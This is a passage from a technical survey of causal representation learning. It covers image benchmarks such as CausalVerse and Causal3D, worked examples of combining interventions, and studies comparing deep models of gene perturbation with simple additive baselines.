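An erratum to the published paper, which followed discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, clarifies whether different settings always produce different images. It explains that the halo reveals the separate angles. This matters because if two settings of the angles could give the same photograph, failing to tell them apart would not be a flaw in the method. The erratum also corrects a statement about the R² score for the multi-view method, explaining that variables outside the shared group need not score near zero when the settings are correlated.

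Later papers have used the tunnel for other tasks:

- *CIDER-FM* estimates how red brightness affects a light sensor when the polariser angles are hidden. It works from a table of settings and readings, and does not try to recover the angles.
- *CDFM* (2026) introduces a causal discovery model trained entirely on synthetic data, which does well at recovering the graph between the tunnel's measured variables.
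- *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) does use the images, but it fits linear regressions to features from CLIP, a pretrained network for images and text.

In each of these experiments, the method receives the variables or the values to predict. None recovers the five settings from unlabelled photographs, so they don't improve on the 2025 scores. Still, the success of *CDFM* suggests that, for this machine, finding the variables is harder than finding the arrows between known variables.

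### CausalVerse: information without separation

The tunnel has only one kind of scene, while CausalVerse, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 24, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. Its simulated scenes show people in rooms, objects obeying simple physical laws, robot arms and city traffic. Users can change the underlying variables and graphs, but the images lack the sensor noise of a real camera.

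The main comparison used three physics scenes: a ball that rolls across a table and up a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and a ray of light entering inky water. Chen and colleagues trained four kinds of CRL method without the true values, and a supervised network with them. These are the averages over the three scenes:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
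| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The "sufficient change" method uses an environment label, which here is the camera position. The contrastive learning in this table matches altered copies of an image. It is a different method from the intervention-based one that Gamella and colleagues tested.

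The supervised network shows that the variables are visible in the images. The CRL methods, except for mechanism sparsity, also kept most of the information, as their high R² shows. But their low MCC means that single coordinates did not correspond to single variables. Someone using such a code could predict the spring's compression from all the coordinates together, but wouldn't know which coordinate to change to compress the spring.

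The theory predicts this result for the multi-view method and for this kind of contrastive learning. Their guarantees cover groups of variables rather than individual ones, so a low MCC doesn't count against them. The high R² may not come entirely from the CRL training, because all the methods start from ResNet-18, a network already trained on ordinary photographs. A probe on its original features might score well too, and without that baseline we can't tell how much the CRL training added.

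The scenes themselves also depress the MCC. The cylinder's height h, its radius r and the spring's stiffness k vary freely, but exact formulas give the other two variables:

mass ∝ hr²
compression ∝ mass/k

A code that stored only h, r and k would therefore contain everything. Yet if its two spare coordinates held unrelated noise, its MCC would be 3/5, because the score demands a separate coordinate for each of the five variables. The other scenes have the same problem:

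| Scene | True variables | Freely varying | MCC of a code with only those | MCC of sufficient change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the slope | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Cylinder and spring | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Light refraction | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The last two columns are very close. This may be a coincidence, since a code that mixes its variables could get the same scores. But a code can be much better than an MCC of 0.58 makes it look. The supervised network avoids this problem because it is trained on labels for all the variables, including the redundant ones. An unsupervised method doesn't need to store a cylinder's mass if it already encodes the height and radius.

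Results on video were worse. In one study, five methods, including the iVAE, had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25 and an R² between 0.49 and 0.65 on videos of falling objects and of a robot arm. Their codes had lost much of the information about the hidden variables and mixed what remained.

### Wrong labels and satisfied assumptions

None of the data in the main comparison satisfied all the methods' assumptions. The theorem behind sufficient change requires at least 2n + 1 environments, where n is the number of latent variables that change between them, but the scenes had only four camera positions. Mechanism sparsity assumes a sparse graph, but sparsity was not enforced.

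Chen and colleagues tested two further violations on images of people in four different rooms, using the room as the environment label. Using only one room made the results of sufficient change slightly worse. Wrong room labels made them much worse, and R² fell to −6.77, which means the squared error was almost eight times what always guessing the average would give. A code with no information should score about zero, so the probe must have learned a relation that failed badly on new images. The supervised network, which doesn't need room labels, still had an R² of 0.69.

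This result is a warning for anyone who applies these methods to data from several hospitals or laboratories. A program given a wrong environment label looks for differences that don't exist, rather than just having less information, as it would if the label were missing.

For the opposite test, Chen and colleagues rendered a new version of the spring scene with enough camera positions to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the MCC of sufficient change clearly improved. The new dataset had 40,040 images, about as many as the original, so the improvement didn't come from extra data. The result supports the view that part of the gap comes from violated assumptions, although the test covers only one method and one scene.

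It is less clear that the theorem explains the improvement. Moving the camera changes how the cylinder looks, but not how its height, radius or stiffness is distributed. Comparing camera positions can therefore separate these variables from the effects of the viewpoint, but it gives no direct reason to separate height from radius, because neither distribution changes between positions. An environment with softer springs or taller cylinders would test that better.

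### Changing the task while keeping the constraint

If training is part of the problem, changing the training task might help. Li and colleagues tested this on CausalVerse by changing only what the program had to predict and keeping each method's causal constraint fixed. For images, they tested the sufficient change method on the ball on the slope. For video, they tested TDRL, a method that constrains how the latent variables evolve from frame to frame, on the robot arm in the study, a scene with 57 changing variables.

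| Task | Images: MCC | Images: R² | Video: MCC | Video: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Reconstruct from a corrupted image | 0.57 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Predict another view | 0.44 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Predict the next frame | – | – | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Predict a cluster | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Fill in hidden parts | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
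| Reconstruct intermediate features | – | – | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Contrastive learning did best in both settings. For images, the program had to pick out another view of the same scene from among other scenes. For video, it had to match the frames so far with the correct next frame. In both cases, it can ignore details that don't help to tell the candidates apart, whereas reconstruction rewards it for storing them. (For images, "reconstruction" here means reconstructing the features that a frozen ResNet-18 extracts, not the pixels.)

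The contrastive task also had an advantage on images, because it trained the program on pairs of pictures known to show the same ball. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the task of predicting another view used the same pairs but did slightly worse than plain reconstruction.

The best task depends on the constraint. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the image constraint with a penalty that encourages each latent variable to affect only a few of the decoded features. With this penalty, the MCC was 0.40 for plain reconstruction, 0.43 for filling in hidden parts, 0.46 for predicting a shared target from several views, and 0.47 for reconstruction from corrupted images. Filling in hidden parts, the worst task under the first constraint, now beat plain reconstruction.

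These differences are large enough to matter, but the tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs, and random seeds made a big difference in Locatello and colleagues' study of VAEs. The higher MCC of contrastive learning in the image experiment is also an empirical finding that the causal constraint doesn't explain. The method divides its code into "style" coordinates, which vary with the camera position, and "content" coordinates, which don't. The environment label constrains only the style coordinates, but Li and colleagues score the content coordinates. These have the same independent Gaussian prior as a standard VAE, which can't identify the true variables.

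### Causal3D: the same scenes as tables and pictures

The light tunnel and CausalVerse both test whether a program can find variables in images. *CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also lets researchers check how hard the graph would be to find if the variables were already known. Each of its 19 simulated datasets pairs 10,000 samples of images with a table of the true values. If causal discovery fails even on the table, researchers can learn little about representation learning from a failure on the images. Standard methods often performed poorly on the tables, and their accuracy, averaged over scenes, tended to fall as the number of variables rose from two to five.

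Eight of the datasets follow real physics, such as Hooke's law for a spring. The other 11 follow invented rules, such as one linking the radius of a sphere to the height of a box. Liu and colleagues showed a few images to general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the models did much better on the physical scenes than on the invented ones. Those models are now long out of date, but the comparison would still help to show whether a model found a rule in the images or had already learned it from text about physics.

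Liu and colleagues provide weaker evidence for CRL than the other two benchmarks do. They tested CausalVAE, DEAR and two related VAEs by changing one learned variable and looking at the decoded image. Making a block lighter reduced the compression of the spring beneath it, while changing the compression didn't change the block's weight, as it should. Some images were distorted, and some changes affected more than the intended property. The comparison uses example images and reports no recovery score. Many of these models also receive labels or part of the causal graph, so correct images don't show that the models discovered the graph's arrows.

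## Predicting the effects of interventions never tried

The main practical argument for a causal latent model is that it can predict the results of experiments nobody has run. Moran and Aragam write that machine-learning researchers widely recognise the value of causal models for transfer to unseen tasks. Such predictions are useful in genetics. A laboratory that can switch on 105 genes needs 105 experiments to test each gene alone, but 5,460 to test every pair and 187,460 to test every group of three.

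A causal latent model would learn from the single experiments and predict the combinations by changing several of its equations at once. The argument that this works has four premises:

1. The mechanisms are stable, so changing two equations leaves all the others as they were.
2. The code contains the right variables, so the program changes the same equation as the real intervention.
3. The graph is right, so the change spreads to the right variables.
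4. The decoder still works for combinations of latent values that never occurred in training.

### Combining two single interventions

Take the two-block scene again, with z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + ε₂. Intervention A raises the left block's average brightness to 2. Intervention B cuts the right block off from the left one and gives it an average of 1. To predict the combination, a causal model replaces both equations:

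| Condition | Average left | Average right |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 2 | 1.6 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B, causal model | 2 | 1 |
| A and B, adding the separate changes | 2 | 2.6 |

The last row is wrong because 1.6 of the right block's brightness came through an arrow that B removes.

Mixing the variables can make the causal prediction wrong. Suppose the code stores w = z₁ + z₂ instead of z₁, and the program treats A as an intervention on w. Under A, w averages 3.6. To predict the combination of A and B, the program sets the average of w to 3.6 and the average of z₂ to 1, so it predicts a left block with brightness 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 instead of 2. The single experiments are enough to detect this mixing. A changes z₂, and B changes w from 0 to 1, so each coordinate would have to cause the other, which no acyclic graph allows.

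Wrong codes that do fit all the single experiments are less harmful. Let p₀, p_A and p_B be the densities of the photographs in the untouched batch and after each intervention. Each intervention replaces one factor of the joint distribution, and the camera's effect cancels in the ratios, so

p_AB(x) = p_A(x) · p_B(x) / p₀(x)

The right-hand side contains no latent variables and no graph. Any causal model that fits the three batches exactly, and gives A and B different targets, must therefore predict the same combination. For example, the false model in which a linear mixture reverses the arrow still predicts the correct averages, 1 and 2, when someone adds 1 to both equations.

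This helps explain a guarantee that Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove alongside their theorem on soft interventions. Their method leaves each variable mixed with its ancestors, yet with unlimited data it can predict the effects of any combination of training interventions that have different targets. If two interventions change the same equation, we can't tell from the single experiments what happens when both apply, unless we make a further assumption, such as that their shifts add up.

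Having the correct variables matters more when an untried intervention is also of a new kind. To see the effect of fixing the right block's brightness at 3, we need a coordinate that stores only that brightness. If the coordinate stores z₁ + z₂ instead, fixing it at 3 gives the right block a brightness of 3 − z₁.

The formula also requires accurate densities in the region where the combined intervention's data would fall, and there may be very little training data there. Suppose two independent blocks each have mean brightness 0 and standard deviation 1, and each intervention raises one block's mean by 3. Among 1,000 photographs with only the left block shifted, about one has a right block brighter than 3. The decoder has to learn what two bright blocks look like together from very few images.

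### Extrapolation without a graph

Some theorems about unseen interventions do not involve a latent graph. In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023) study actions with adjustable strength and ask what effects they have outside the range of strengths already tried.

In a one-variable version, an action a shifts a hidden variable, z = a + v, where v is Gaussian noise with variance 1. We observe an image of z and an outcome y, which equals z² plus noise. The experimenter has tried actions between −1 and 1 and wants the average outcome at a = 3, which is 3² + 1 = 10. Regressing y on a can't determine this average, because many curves agree between −1 and 1 but differ at 3. But the noise v sometimes makes z 3 or larger, so the data include outcomes for large values of z.

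Recovering z up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) is enough to use this information:

1. Suppose the code is ẑ = 2z + 1. Regressing it on the action gives an average of 2a + 1, which is 7 at a = 3.
2. Regressing the outcome on the code gives y = ((ẑ − 1)/2)² plus noise.
3. Averaging this function over codes centred on 7, with the noise estimated from the training data, gives 10.

The factor 2 and the shift cancel. A code that stored z³ would not work this way, because its average, a³ + 3a, is not linear in a. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder with a penalty whenever the average code departs from a linear function of the action. They prove that an invertible encoder satisfying this constraint recovers the hidden variables up to an affine map.

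The proof assumes that actions affect the latent variables linearly, that there are at least as many action variables as latent ones, and that the actions vary continuously over some region. The noise must be able to take any value. It may be correlated with the noise in the outcome, in which case the method includes the estimated v as an extra input to the second regression. The latent variables may also affect each other linearly, since this only changes how strongly each action moves each variable and how the noise terms correlate.

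In simulations with 2, 4 and 10 latent variables, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained their method on actions between −1 and 1 and tested it on actions between −3 and −1. It had a much lower error than a neural network that predicted the outcome directly from the action, and did about as well as a version that received the true latent variables. In a separate test of recovering the latent variables, a plain autoencoder and a VAE did clearly worse than their method. All of these data satisfied the linearity assumption.

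*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) covers discrete actions, such as switching a gene on or off. It assumes that each perturbation adds a fixed vector to the latent variables, and that when perturbations are combined, their vectors add up. If the latent variables are Gaussian and the training perturbations shift them in enough different directions, the data determine the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection.

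Rotating the code does not affect the predictions here, because the shifts rotate with it. Suppose intervening on one gene shifts the latent variables by (1, 0) and intervening on another shifts them by (0, 1). In a code rotated by 45 degrees, these shifts become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their sum, (0, 1.41), is the true combined shift, (1, 1), rotated by 45 degrees, so the decoder still returns the right cells.

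The guarantee covers only perturbations that are linear combinations of those already tried. It does not extend to a gene nobody has switched on, unless outside information relates that gene to others. It also excludes intervention B in the block scene, because B cuts an arrow, which is not a fixed shift.

One simulation shows that the decoder can fail even when the predicted latent distribution is right. The program learned the latent variables up to an affine map and correctly predicted their distribution for an unseen combination. But most of that distribution lay outside the training range, and the decoded data did not fully match the true data.

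### Training on single genes and predicting pairs

Subramanian and colleagues decoded images of blocks under interventions absent from training, but cells are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues used a 2019 Perturb-seq dataset in which Norman and colleagues had raised the activity of one or two genes at a time in leukaemia cells. The dataset covers 105 single genes and 112 pairs, with 8,907 untreated cells and 99,590 treated ones. Zhang and colleagues' model took the activity of 5,000 genes per cell as input and had 105 latent variables. They trained it only on the untreated cells and the single-gene experiments.

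Measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody has before-and-after pairs. The method therefore generates its own "after" cells:

1. An encoder turns an untreated cell into noise terms.
2. A second network picks a latent variable as the target of the intervention and chooses the size of the shift.
3. An SCM with a learned graph turns the noise and the shift into latent variables.
4. A decoder turns these into gene activity.

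Training compares the generated cells with the real treated ones using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two populations. For a pair of genes, the program applies both shifts at once.

On the unseen pairs, the average R² was 0.98 over all genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes whose activity changed most. R² here measures how well the predicted average activity of each gene matches the real one. Because genes differ greatly in their normal activity, a high R² over all genes is weak evidence that a model predicts the effects of interventions well. For example, if normal activity has a variance of 1 across genes and an intervention changes each gene's activity by about 0.1, predicting no change gives an R² of 0.99.

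An experiment in the paper's appendix confirms that the score is insensitive. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their model and tested it again on the pairs:

| Version | MMD (lower is better) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.432 | 0.978 |
| No causal layer | 0.427 | 0.978 |
| No comparison of populations in training | 3.358 | 0.972 |

The last version generated cells whose distribution was badly wrong, but its R² hardly fell. More importantly, the first two rows show that removing the causal layer made no difference beyond the standard error of 0.006. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the version without this layer may better capture some pairs that act non-additively, because it imposes less structure.

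There is also a theoretical reason why the graph adds little to predicting the effects of pairs of interventions here. Their program uses linear causal equations and interventions that shift a variable, so the effects of two interventions add up in latent space whatever the graph is. A flexible decoder can learn the effects that the graph's arrows would otherwise represent. The graph might still be useful for understanding the cell.

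The predictions were good for some pairs, such as ETS2 with CEBPE, and wrong for others, such as ETS2 with DUSP9. Yet a smaller model with seven latent variables learned an arrow from DUSP9 to ETS2, which agrees with earlier findings by Norman and colleagues. A plausible arrow between two genes therefore doesn't guarantee that the method can predict the effect of activating both.

Simulated data give better evidence that causal structure can matter. In a system with five latent variables, Zhang and colleagues fixed the intervention targets to be either correct or wrong. With two targets swapped, the MMD for single interventions was 0.058, close to the 0.047 for correct targets. For unseen pairs of interventions, it was 0.181 with the swapped targets and 0.041 with the correct ones. Models that fitted the single interventions exactly would have made the same predictions for pairs, so the swapped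 model probably had small errors that grew when it combined interventions.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their predictions with those of any other method. The obvious rival is simple addition.

### Seven deep models against addition

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) made this comparison for seven other models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five of them, scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were foundation models, pretrained on large collections of cells and then adapted to this task. The other two were GEARS, which uses known relations between genes, and CPA, an autoencoder that adds up perturbation effects in latent space. None of the seven learns a causal graph among latent variables.

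The test used the same experiments by Norman and colleagues, in a version with 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and predicted the other half. The additive baseline used no pairs at all. It predicts

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

on a logarithmic scale. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, in each case averaged over five random splits of the pairs. Other ways of measuring the error gave the same overall result.

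Addition works well here because most effects do add up. Among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions, or about 4%, where the activity differed from the sum by more than noise would explain. A better model has to predict these interactions, which addition by definition cannot do. But none of the deep models identified interactions better than a baseline that always predicts normal activity. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT didn't vary between perturbations.

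For single genes absent from training, no deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average over the training perturbations. The most accurate method was a linear model that had learned about the perturbations from experiments on another cell type.

The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and ran the models with their default settings as far as possible, though Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did ask the developers to check the code. They tested no causal latent model, so their result doesn't refute the argument for one. It does show that a high score on pairs of interventions means little without a comparison to simply adding the single effects.

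### Replies and later models

Some researchers attribute deep models' poor results to the scores used to evaluate them. A 2025 reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tests 13 scores on 14 datasets and finds that common ones, including the mean squared error, are often bad at distinguishing informative predictions from uninformative ones. With better scores, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases also beat the additive baseline for pairs of perturbations.

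Other results still favour simple methods. *Systema* finds that simple averages do about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets. In November 2026, *The Delta Gap* reported that a trivial linear model beat all the deep variants it tested on another large dataset. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that beats GEARS, scGPT and a newer model, State, in cell types absent from training. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" on foundation models. For interventions on pairs of genes, *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* calls adding the two single-gene effects the decisive control for any model.

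von Kügelgen and colleagues ran this control for their model of additive latent shifts. On the data of Norman and colleagues, it did better than three earlier deep models, including GEARS, but only about as well as a linear regression that adds shifts directly to gene activity. They suggest noise as a reason, because in their simulations the nonlinear model lost its advantage as noise increased. On a second dataset, the differences between methods were smaller, and all of them were much further from the accuracy of a repeated experiment. That dataset has few cells to learn from. According to *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025), it contains 3,036 cells for 28 single-gene perturbations, or about 108 each.

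A causal latent model has since produced more encouraging results. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that earlier causal methods did badly because most variation between cells has nothing to do with the intervention. The identifiability theorems assume that interventions reach every latent variable, but real experiments change only a few of them, and the unrelated variation ends up in the learned representation.

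PerturbedVAE, a model by Jiang and colleagues, splits each cell's latent code into a background part and a part that responds to interventions, and learns a causal graph only over the second part. A training penalty encourages treated and untreated cells to have similar background codes. Jiang and colleagues describe the model's gains over other methods as particularly strong when it is trained on single-gene interventions and tested on unseen pairs of genes.

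These gains may not come from the graph, since separating out the background could improve the predictions without it. Recovering the right latent variables also doesn't by itself ensure correct predictions for pairs, because it doesn't determine how the learned equations respond to a new kind of input. The model receives a list of 1s and 0s marking the active genes. During training on single genes, each list contains a single 1, but the list for a pair contains two.

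The clearest improvement over adding single-gene effects comes from a model with no causal graph. In *OCCAM*, Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly simple neural network to turn an untreated cell into a treated one, given a description of the target gene. For a pair, the network applies the two genes' effects one after the other, in both orders, and averages the results. They trained it on 105 single genes and used 20 pairs only to choose which version to keep. On the remaining 111 pairs, it predicted both the activity levels and the pattern of changes better than adding the measured single effects did. The improvement held whether or not a pair's effects nearly add up.

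Applying two effects in sequence can give a different result from changing two equations in a causal model. In the block scene, a network might learn that A adds 2 to the left block and 1.6 to the right one, and that B sets the right block to about 1. Applying A and then B gives the correct average of 1 for the right block. The opposite order gives 2.6, so the network would predict 1.8, the average of the two results. A causal model could do better on pairs like this, where one intervention blocks the effect of the other. To show that it does, researchers would need to compare it with Bendidi and colleagues' network as well as with adding the effects.
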